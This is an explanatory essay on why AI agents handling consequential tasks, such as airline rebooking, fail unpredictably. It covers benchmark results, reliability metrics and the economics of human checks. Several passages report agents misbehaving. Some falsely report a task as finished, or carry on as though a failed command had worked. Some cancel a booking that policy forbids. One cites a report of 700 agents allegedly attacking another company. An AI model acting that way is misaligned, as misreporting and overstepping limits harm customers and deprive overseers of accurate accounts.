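# Why AI agents that carry out consequential tasks are hard to deploy: costly errors and learning from live experience

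## What is the problem with letting AI agents act in the world?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools that read or change things outside it. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It can only produce text on its own, so ordinary software around it turns that text into action. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on agents, describes how this works. The software gives the model the user's request and a history of what has happened so far, and the model outputs either the next action or a statement that the job is finished. If it outputs an action, the software carries it out, adds the result to the history and repeats the process. Each action is a tool call, meaning one request by the agent to outside software, such as searching flights or issuing a refund.

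The word "agent" is older than language models. Wooldridge and Jennings defined an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, starts from this definition and adds that an agent must revise its behaviour as results come in. A script that refunds every cancelled flight by a fixed rule is therefore not an agent, because nothing it encounters changes what it does next.

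A chatbot only answers questions, so if it gets a baggage allowance wrong, a person still has to read the answer, believe it and pack accordingly, and can notice the mistake at any of those points. An agent can put a mistake into the airline's records before anyone has a chance to notice it. Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the International AI Safety Report 2026, made the same distinction in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, saying that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", while agents can work on a problem for hours or days. Agents also have to meet a different standard of success. A chatbot's answer can pass for good if it reads well, but *AI Agent Systems* (2026) points out that tasks with several steps are judged by the end result, however plausible the text produced along the way.

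This matters most in consequential tasks, meaning those in which an error causes someone to lose money, time or rights, or puts their safety at risk. Examples range from flying a plane to changing a passenger's seat.

### One request to an airline agent

Suppose an airline has an AI agent that helps passengers by chat. The agent can look up and change bookings, search for flights and issue refunds. A passenger whose meeting has moved asks to fly to Lisbon on Thursday instead of Friday. The airline allows the change without a fee and refunds the difference if the new flight is cheaper.

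| Step | What the agent does | Can the airline undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Looks up the booking | Nothing to undo; the call only reads |
| 2 | Searches Thursday's flights to Lisbon | Nothing to undo; the call only reads |
| 3 | Tells the passenger that one flight costs €40 less, and asks whether to book it | Yes, with a correction, if the passenger has not yet acted on it |
| 4 | Moves the booking to Thursday | Only while the Friday seat is still free |
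| 5 | Refunds €40 to the passenger's card | Only by asking for the money back |
| 6 | Reports that everything is done | Yes, with a correction, if it arrives in time |

The agent could repeat the first two steps a hundred times and waste only computing time. Steps 4 and 5 may be hard to undo, even though the booking system will accept a second change as readily as the first. Another customer may have bought the Friday seat in the meantime, and the next available seat may cost twice as much. Whether an action can be undone depends on what other people have done since, which the software does not control.

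A harmless step can also carry an earlier error forward. Suppose the passenger has two bookings to Lisbon, a month apart, and the agent picks the wrong one at step 1. Every later call goes through without an error message. The passenger gets a confirmation, loses a flight that was fine, and still holds a ticket for Friday. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises a similar concern from the report, that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage.

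Agents in late 2026 can do all of this. Consumers can hand everyday errands to commercial assistants such as Muse and Gemini Spark, or run open-source ones such as OpenClaw, all of which *Sapien* lists as general-purpose agents. Large firms use agents for harder work. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents that help DBS Bank prepare credit memos, and agents at Duke Energy that coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electrical grid. People at both firms remain responsible for the final analysis or decision, and Lorica found that production agents generally work within clear boundaries, especially where mistakes carry consequences. He also warns that most published results come from vendors or from the firms themselves. So the airline's difficulty is usually that its agent will handle most requests well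 and a few badly, rather than that it cannot change a booking. Agents' measured reliability still trails what they can do on a good run.

### How an agent learns from trying

A new clerk who mixed up two bookings would learn from the mistake. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and a training program adjusts it to make the ones that score well more likely.

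Suppose the developers let the model attempt the Lisbon request a thousand times, each time in a fresh copy of the airline's systems. The attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A scoring program then checks whether each copy ended up with the right booking on the right flight and €40 refunded to the card. If 600 attempts pass, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices in those 600 slightly more likely and the choices in the other 400 slightly less likely. Then it moves on to another request. The score is the reward signal, a number that training raises and that stands in for what people want. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them, and without it the model would keep repeating the best method it already had.

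The method needs a great many attempts, partly because the score comes late. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents' tasks take from 10 to more than 100 tool calls, often with a single score at the end. A failed attempt therefore gives little indication of which call went wrong, so training relies on comparing many attempts at the same task.

That requires a task which developers can reset and run again. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, calls such tasks "grindable" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast). Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the same code. Shopping on Amazon is not grindable, even though it is easy to score by whether the item arrived, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers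 can build clones of websites for agents to practise on, but Patel notes that this still takes a lot of labour. The airline's live service has one passenger and one Friday seat, so nobody can rerun the request to see what a different choice would have done, and 400 failed attempts would leave 400 people with the wrong ticket.

### Why each round of learning can only grow a little

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument about the pace of AI on this difficulty. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data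 for improving the software. This loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the previous one.

Some arithmetic, with invented figures, makes the limit plain. Let the airline accept losses of €1,000 a week from its agent's errors, and let an average error cost €100. That allows ten errors. If the agent errs on 5% of requests, the airline can give it 200 requests a week. In general

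n ≤ B / (p × c),

where n is the number of live requests in a round, B the loss the airline will accept, p the error rate and c the cost of an average error. If the agent learns enough from those 200 requests to halve its error rate, the next round can have 400. To reach about 200,000 the error rate has to fall a thousandfold, which takes ten halvings in a row, and the agent must learn each one from a round no larger than the last improvement allowed. In chess c is zero and the limit disappears. A faithful simulation has nearly the same effect, since most of the practice then happens where errors are free.

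The argument depends on two conditions: errors are costly, and the task is hard to simulate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard booking travel and customer service as "far less consequential than driving", but still costly enough that learning from real-world experience is "not straightforward". They don't estimate that cost, and the travel case is weaker than the driving one. An airline's B is a budgeted amount of money, so a developer with enough money could raise it and compensate the passengers. That would not be an acceptable way to deal with road deaths.

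They also expect slow progress for reasons that do not depend on the size of a single error. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so the loop may have to run again in each industry and sometimes in each firm. An agent that has learned one airline's unwritten exceptions, for example, has learned little about another's. Privacy concerns stop firms from pooling the data their agents gather. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the pair say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system.

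### The case that agents will need little live learning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects the opposite. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that early language models trained on a narrow range of text did badly on anything else, and that broad competence came once developers trained on a wide sweep of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path as its tasks widen from mathematics contests to code and then to much else. In his view, an agent can pick up the rest of what it needs within its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. A window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) holds what a person would need days or weeks to read, and a model can learn from it without any change to its weights. On this view,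 the airline's agent could learn the refund policy by reading the manual and last year's chats before it meets its first passenger, without having to botch refunds first. Amodei thinks that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough", though he adds that he does not know for sure.

Amodei's evidence is programming, where some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write code themselves and users rarely complain that the agent lacks months of experience on the job. Patel objected that a codebase is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. An airline falls somewhere in between, because its fare rules are written down but much of its clerks' discretion is not. Amodei also acknowledged that unreliable computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites through a screen) was holding back deployment. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen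 from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect that training models in thousands of varied simulated settings would teach them to adapt quickly to new tasks. They estimate that this would require roughly 10,000 years of practice, measured by the time people would need for the same tasks. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues concede that the narrow training of 2025 produced skills that deteriorated in situations not seen in training, and they doubt that their proposal would automate all work. Their company builds such simulated settings, so they have a stake in the question.

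There is some direct evidence from customer service. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, built a simulated support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. In the workshop version, *Corecraft*, they report that one pass of training there raised an open model's score from 25.37% to 36.76% on tasks it had not seen. The model, GLM 4.6, also improved on a separate test of retail service. Amodei's view predicts this kind of transfer, but the trained model still failed more than three-fifths of the unseen tasks, and every customer was simulated. The researchers work at Surge AI, which makes such environments.

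The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a different reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that live learning matters but denies that it must be slow. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that machines have needed decades probably because they learn too little from each hour of experience, and that there is no reason to assume this will last. If they learned more from each hour, p in the arithmetic above would fall faster for the same n. An agent that needed ten muddled bookings instead of ten thousand would cost the airline little.

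That is a sound objection to any fixed speed limit, but it relies on an ability that current models lack. Patel estimates that during training they learn about a millionth as efficiently as humans. They learn far more efficiently within a single session, but what they learn there isn't automatically stored in their weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed doubt that simulation can make up for this. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world from experience. They too have a company, which aims to build agents that learn this way.

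In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they maintain that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Customer service involves both kinds of task. A program can confirm that €40 reached the right card, but it cannot so easily judge whether the company should have waived the fee for a passenger with a dying parent.

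In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI soon automating AI research and then transforming the world. The two groups disagree less about the next few years than those titles suggest. None of the five would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still could not reliably carry out "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. They write that a human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure but would not send the customer to London by accident. An AI agent might get lost on the website for no apparent reason, book nothing, and then report that it had finished. The *AI 2027* authors think such flaws will plausibly be gone within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

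## Why do capable agents still fail unpredictably?

An agent that can do a task will not necessarily succeed every time. One reason is that tasks have many steps, and the small chance of error at each step adds up. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting 20 steps right in a row is about 82% (0.99^20). Over 100 steps, the chance falls to about 37%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. It also assumes that the agent never fixes its mistakes, although agents often do. An airline agent that opens the wrong Lisbon booking may notice that the date doesn't match what the passenger wrote and look for another booking. If the agent fixes four out of five errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of getting through 20 steps rises from 82% to 96%.

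Errors can also make further errors more likely. OpenRouter, a company that connects software to many AI models, published test results on its *τ²-Bench* page that include a run in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, tried to book a flight with payments that did not add up to the fare. The booking tool rejected the call, and the agent repeated it dozens of times, getting the same error message each time, until the run hit its limit of 200 steps. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found in *SABER* that agents make more errors as a conversation grows, because they lose track of their instructions and act on outdated information.

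Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon also examined whether all steps matter equally. They compared agents' runs on simulated airline and shop tasks with correct solutions and counted the extra or missing tool calls. On the airline tasks, one extra or missing call that changed something, such as a cancellation or a refund, cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model. One extra or missing look-up cut them by 4% to 19%. Only 14% to 18% of all steps changed anything, or about three steps in a task of 20. If only those three mattered, an agent with 99% success per step would complete the task 97% of the time.

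The scoring partly explains this result. It mainly compares the final records with the correct ones, so a needless look-up alone cannot make the agent fail a task, while a needless refund nearly always does. A look-up that leads to the wrong booking, as in the Lisbon example, is still a serious error.

### A test with a simulated customer

Most of the evidence on customer-service agents comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tasks built at Sierra, a company that makes such agents. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The airline version has 50 tasks and a database of 500 invented customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The online shop version has 115 tasks.

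In one airline task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. Her ticket is basic economy, which the airline's policy doesn't allow the agent to change. But she bought it less than 24 hours ago, so the agent may cancel it and book a new one. The agent has to look up the booking, apply both rules, explain this to her and get her agreement. The software enforces only some of the airline's rules. For example, it rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile but accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

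When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's messages contain particular facts, such as a total price. The task passes only if every check that applies succeeds. In another of OpenRouter's runs, GPT-4o-mini correctly moved five business-class bookings to economy, then told the customer that this had saved $14,965. The correct figure was $23,553, so the task failed.

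This kind of grading is fast and needs no human judge, but an agent can pass even if it misbehaves. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, and the database would still look right.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

OpenRouter also ran GPT-4o-mini more than once on the same customer request to cancel a booking that was non-cancellable under the policy. In one run the agent cited the rule and refused. In another it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund. This agent could have the same average score as one that always handles half of its tasks correctly and always fails the other half.

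Yao and colleagues introduced a measure that does. They define pass^k as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four successes in five attempts, for example, pass^2 is 6/10, because six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes.

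Two agents can both succeed in 90% of attempts but differ widely in pass^8, the chance that an agent completes a task in all eight of eight attempts. If an agent always completes nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 0.90. If it instead has an independent 10% chance of failing each attempt at every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

The steady agent is much easier to deploy. If it always fails on group bookings, the airline will discover this in testing and can then send those bookings to its staff, while the agent handles everything else with almost no errors. The erratic agent may fail on any request, so the airline has to check every case or accept that one passenger in ten gets the wrong result. Testing is also less informative, since a request that went well in the test may go badly a week later.

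The steady agent's advantage depends on whether the airline can recognise the troublesome requests before the agent acts on them. If those requests have only an obscure combination of fare rules in common, the failures will look random until somebody works out the pattern.

The erratic agent is better, however, when one success in several attempts is enough. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, written pass@8, is almost 1, compared with 0.90 for the steady agent. This is useful in programming, where a developer can run several attempts through automatic tests and keep one that works. An airline can't do the same with refunds, because each attempt takes effect when the agent makes it.

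How far apart two such agents can be depends on their average:

| Average success rate | pass^8 if failures strike at random | pass^8 if the same tasks always fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Real agents fall in between. In the original tests of 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its failures had been purely random, its pass^8 would have been 2%. So it could do some tasks almost every time, but succeeded only some of the time on many others. On the airline tasks it averaged only 35%. The code repository for *τ-bench* lists a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that succeeded in 46% of airline attempts but had a pass^4 of 22.5%.

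Yao and colleagues manually reviewed 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In a third of them, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which lamp to send. In a quarter, it chose the wrong action, usually because it misapplied a rule. In the rest, it gave the customer wrong information, left information out, or completed only part of a request. When the researchers removed the policy document, GPT-4o's score in the shop fell by only about four points, since common sense covers most of a shop's rules. Its score on the airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%.

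### Scores since 2024

Sierra released an extended version, τ²-bench, in June 2025. It added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. For example, the customer may have to change a setting on their own phone while the agent gives instructions. On 18 March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which added banking tasks and voice calls and corrected many of the older tasks.

Agents have nearly solved the telecom tasks. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a collection of published scores, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. With an average of 99.3%, pass^8, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all eight attempts, is at least about 0.945, even if the failures are completely random. The same Claude model led the retail tasks with 91.9%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*.

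An agent's results in one kind of customer service are little help in predicting its results in another, however. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests hosted by the British government, tested GPT-5 on three of the domains, and it scored 94% on telecom, 83% on retail and 58% on airline. The new banking tasks are harder still, because the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 company documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reported at launch that the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of them. When the researchers gave the agent the documents it needed, success rose only to about 40%, so searching was just part of the difficulty.

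The airline scores no longer separate strong models. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, led OpenRouter's table on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%. A month earlier, OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline* had shown the newer Claude Fable 5 first with 80.2%. In the November table, 28 entries were within four points of the top, and many models' scores vary by two or three points from run to run.

That bunching suggests that some of the remaining failures come from the test itself, as OpenRouter acknowledges. The checking program searches for exact strings, so an agent that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails if the program is looking for "23553". The simulated customer also sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asked an agent to cancel two bookings and add up the cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, but the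 answer key required $1,628, which included the bookings the customer wanted to cancel.

Other flaws make agents look better than they are. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how programs grade agents, found 24 airline tasks whose correct solution changes nothing in the database. In most of these, the right response is presumably to refuse, but the checking program cannot distinguish a well-explained refusal from inaction, so an agent that did nothing would pass nearly half of the airline tasks.

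### Faults in the answer key

The original airline tasks had worse problems. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a results page for all 50 tasks, lists 24 as faulty. (These are not the same 24 tasks as in *Veritas*.) Cuadron and colleagues found the faults by reviewing every task. In one, a customer complained about a delay but did not want to change or cancel the flight, and the answer key required the agent to send a $150 voucher. Cuadron and colleagues read the policy as allowing vouchers for delays only when the customer changes or cancels, so an agent that followed it would fail the task.

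They estimate that such faults limited the best possible airline score to about 70%. This limit is higher than the share of sound tasks because an agent could still pass some faulty ones, for instance by guessing which of two credit cards the customer meant. After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and clarified the customers' instructions, GPT-5's score rose from 45% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51% to 72%. About three-fifths of GPT-5's apparent failures disappeared without any change to the model.

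Sierra drew on this work for the corrections of March 2026. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Cao, who works at the travel technology company Amadeus, objects that Sierra rewrote individual tasks but left the ambiguous policy document unchanged. For example, the document forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows any customer to upgrade to a better cabin. It doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight, and some agents allow this while others refuse. The corrected version contains two tasks that depend on this question and have opposite answers, and each gives the simulated customer special instructions meant to produce the expected answer.

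The voucher rule is a similar case. Cuadron and colleagues treat the original answer as an error, while Cao thinks the rule can be read in two ways. Since careful auditors disagree about what the policy requires, it's not surprising that agents do too.

Cao tested three models, four times each, and found that seven airline tasks depended on ambiguities of this kind. The models succeeded in 37% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 51% at the others, and their results varied about 1.6 times as much between attempts. The shop's policy also had two ambiguities, but they did no harm because the shop's software blocks further changes to an order once an agent has changed it, however the agent reads the rule. Cao suggests that agents become inconsistent where the rules are vague and the software doesn't enforce them, though with only two domains to compare, this remains a hypothesis. It would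 apply to a real airline at least as much as to a test, since real fare rules are longer and have more exceptions. A human clerk who is unsure of a rule can ask a supervisor what the company usually does.

### What the Princeton study measured

The broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from average success is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which engineers have to know how a system fails as well as how often. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics:

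| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence indicates its success | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
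| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Compliance; severity of harm |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used the 26 airline tasks without known faults and GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants that require searching the web and working with files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each attempt, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

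For outcome consistency, the score for each task is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent has done the same thing every time. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so that four successes in five counted as no better than three. Four readers pointed this out. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction and gives the final results.

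Outcome consistency in those results ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Turning off the randomness in a model's choice of words doesn't eliminate the variation. The team did this for every model that allowed it, and results still differed because servers carry out the underlying arithmetic slightly differently depending on how busy they are.

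An older set of results shows that agents with similar success rates can differ in consistency. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 sound airline tasks uses the original formula, so its consistency column gives the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed. One agent succeeded on 83.1% of its attempts and had mixed results on 6 of the 26 tasks, while another succeeded on 78.5% and had mixed results on 13.

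Most agents coped well with failing tools and unfamiliar data formats, but rewording a request could make them less accurate. The most reliable agent in the final table lost no accuracy when tools failed, but lost about 16% of its accuracy when the team rephrased the tasks. An airline can expect passengers to phrase the same request in different ways all the time, with one asking to fly on Thursday instead of Friday and another asking to bring the trip forward a day.

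The results on predictability depend on the difference between calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline find the 20% it got wrong.

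Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The team measures discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success, so guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent in the final table, with an 80.0% success rate, scores 0.54. An airline could not usefully pass the cases that agent is unsure about to staff, because its confidence hardly distinguishes its successes from its failures. The team also collected the ratings only after each task was over, when a live agent would already have sent the refund.

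On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common for every model. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. A language model identified the violations, and the researchers acknowledge that its judgements may themselves be unreliable.

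### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have produced only small gains in reliability, though this finding needs some qualification. It fits the view of two of the co-authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy.

Part of the lag comes from the design of the scores, which deliberately exclude how capable an agent is. An agent that always fails a task gets full marks for consistency on it, and the robustness metrics compare an agent only with its own normal performance. The lowest-ranked agent in the final table succeeds in 16.7% of attempts but has an overall reliability of 0.69 out of 1, while the top-ranked agent succeeds in 74.6% and has a reliability of 0.87. Because even a weak agent can score this high, later agents have little room to improve their reliability scores.

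A fairer comparison is how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The top agent's shortfall is 70% smaller than the bottom agent's in accuracy and 58% smaller in reliability. Reliability is still behind, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. These percentages compare two agents and don't measure progress over time. A company that wants to know whether an agent will get refunds right every time would learn more from pass^k, which gives no credit for failing consistently.

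The results from GAIA support the conclusion more strongly. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors, although all the new models were noticeably more accurate. On the airline tasks, reliability improved, but more slowly than accuracy.

The airline evidence is also thin. With 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points, and an average of 80% has a standard error of about eight points. Running each task five times measures performance on those tasks more precisely, but it cannot make up for having so few. The team tried only one way of connecting the models to their tools for each set of tasks, and a different one might have made the agents more or less consistent. The results also cover models only up to mid-2026. Princeton had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final version, and the table has no entry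 for Claude Fable 5.

Whether an agent's reliability needs to be measured separately from its capability depends on how close to perfect it is at the task. Some people object that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. On the telecom tasks, the best agents fail fewer than one attempt in a hundred, so there is little inconsistency left to measure. On the airline tasks, an agent that averages 80% could have anywhere from a 17% to an 80% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task (pass^8), and an airline can find out where its own agent falls only by running the same requests many times.

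## What does an error cost, and when does automation pay?

Whether a success rate of 80% or 99% is good enough depends on what the failures cost. Suppose the airline's agent picks the wrong one of the passenger's two Lisbon bookings and moves it. With invented figures, the airline's average bill for an error of this kind might look like this:

| Part of the cost | How it arises | Average per error |
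| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct loss | The airline gives the passenger a seat it could have sold | $110 |
| Repair | Staff trace the mistake, restore the booking and answer the complaint | $30 |
| Lost trust | 15% of wronged passengers leave, and each would have brought $300 in future profit | $45 |
| Legal liability | One error in 200 leads to a claim that costs $3,000 | $15 |
| Total | | $200 |

The cost of repair should be counted separately because the agent that made a mistake may be unable to fix it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked it to reverse the moves, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that repair may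 have to rely on people or separate systems, because the agent is already wrong about what happened.

An airline remains legally liable for its software's mistakes. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter from five researchers to the US standards agency, cites a 2024 ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay when chatbots invent policies.

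The $200 also leaves out the passenger's unreimbursed losses, such as a missed meeting or a hotel night. She had no say in whether an AI agent would handle her request for a different flight. Some victims have no dealings with the agent's owner. California is suing OpenAI after 700 of its agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that in such cases the hacked company pays for the cleanup.

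### The break-even rule

Let p be the agent's success rate, v the saving on each success compared with having a clerk do the work, and L the average loss per error. The average gain per request is

pv − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when

L/v < p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the number of successes per error. At 95% success, there are 19 successes per error, so automation pays if the average error costs less than 19 times what a success saves. If each success saves the airline $5, errors must cost less than $95 on average. At 99% success, the limit is $495, about five times as high, because the error rate has fallen from 5% to 1%.

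The same rule gives the success rate a task requires, L/(L + v). If an error costs $200 and a success saves $5, the agent has to succeed about 97.6% of the time. Leading agents score 80% on the simulated airline tasks, which would be enough only if the average error cost no more than $20. Many failures cost little, which lowers the average. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses a change may only send the passenger to a clerk.

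The success rate an agent needs therefore depends on the job. The Princeton University letter estimates that agents working on their own in critical infrastructure will need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. As of March 2026, according to the letter, no agent came close. If a task saves $5, automation breaks even at those rates when an average error loses about $5,000 and $500,000, respectively. Most airline bookings need a much lower success rate.

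An airline applying the rule will naturally count only its own losses. At 99% success and $200 per error, it gains $2.95 per request. If each error also costs the passenger $400 that she can't recover, the total loss per error is $600, which is above the $495 limit. The airline still gains $2.95 per request, but the airline and its passengers together lose $1.05.

### What a human check changes

Now suppose a clerk looks at every action before the agent takes it. The check costs h per request and catches a share d of the errors, so the average gain becomes

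pv − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − h.

Suppose the airline's agent succeeds on 95% of requests, each success saves $5, and each error loses $200. Without a check, the airline gains an average of $4.75 per request from successes and loses $10 to errors, for a net loss of $5.25. If a check costs $1 per request and catches 90% of errors, the average loss from errors falls to $1, and the airline gains $2.75 per request.

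| Success rate | Largest loss per error that pays, unchecked | Gain per request at L = $200, unchecked | Gain per request at L = $200, checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $45 | −$15.50 | $1.50 |
| 95% | $95 | −$5.25 | $2.75 |
| 99% | $495 | $2.95 | $3.75 |
| 99.9% | $4,995 | $4.80 | $3.98 |

The check is worth paying for as long as the errors it prevents would cost more than h, or (1 − p)dL > h. With these figures, that is true until the agent succeeds about 99.4% of the time, or about 99.94% if an error costs $2,000.

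This helps explain why coding assistants spread before agents that work alone. According to the Princeton University letter, a programmer who reviews an assistant's output makes up for its moderate reliability. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The 90% row of the table shows the same pattern.

The calculation omits the work of redoing the cases that the check catches. If fixing each one costs $10 more than handling the request from scratch, the gain at 95% falls from $2.75 to $2.30. The calculation also omits the correct actions that the checker will reject, the longer wait for passengers, and the cost of building the agent. At $2.75 per request, a $550,000 project pays for itself after 200,000 requests.

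The largest omission is that clerks also make mistakes, which may work in the agent's favour. If clerks get 2% of requests wrong and each error also costs $200, the airline already loses $4 per request. Compared with those clerks, the unchecked agent at 95% accuracy costs the airline an extra $1.25 per request instead of $5.25.

### Why an average loss can mislead

Two agents each err on 5% of requests. Every error by the first costs $100. Of every 100 errors by the second, 99 cost $20 and one costs $8,020, so its average is also $100. If each success saves $5, both agents lose slightly more than they save, because at a 95% success rate the average error must cost less than $95 for automation to pay.

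A four-week trial would probably reveal this only for the first agent. With 200 requests a week, each agent makes about ten errors a week, or about 40 during the trial. The chance that none of the second agent's 40 errors is severe is about 67% (0.99^40). In that case, the airline would see only errors costing $20 each, conclude that it was well below the limit, and give the agent more work.

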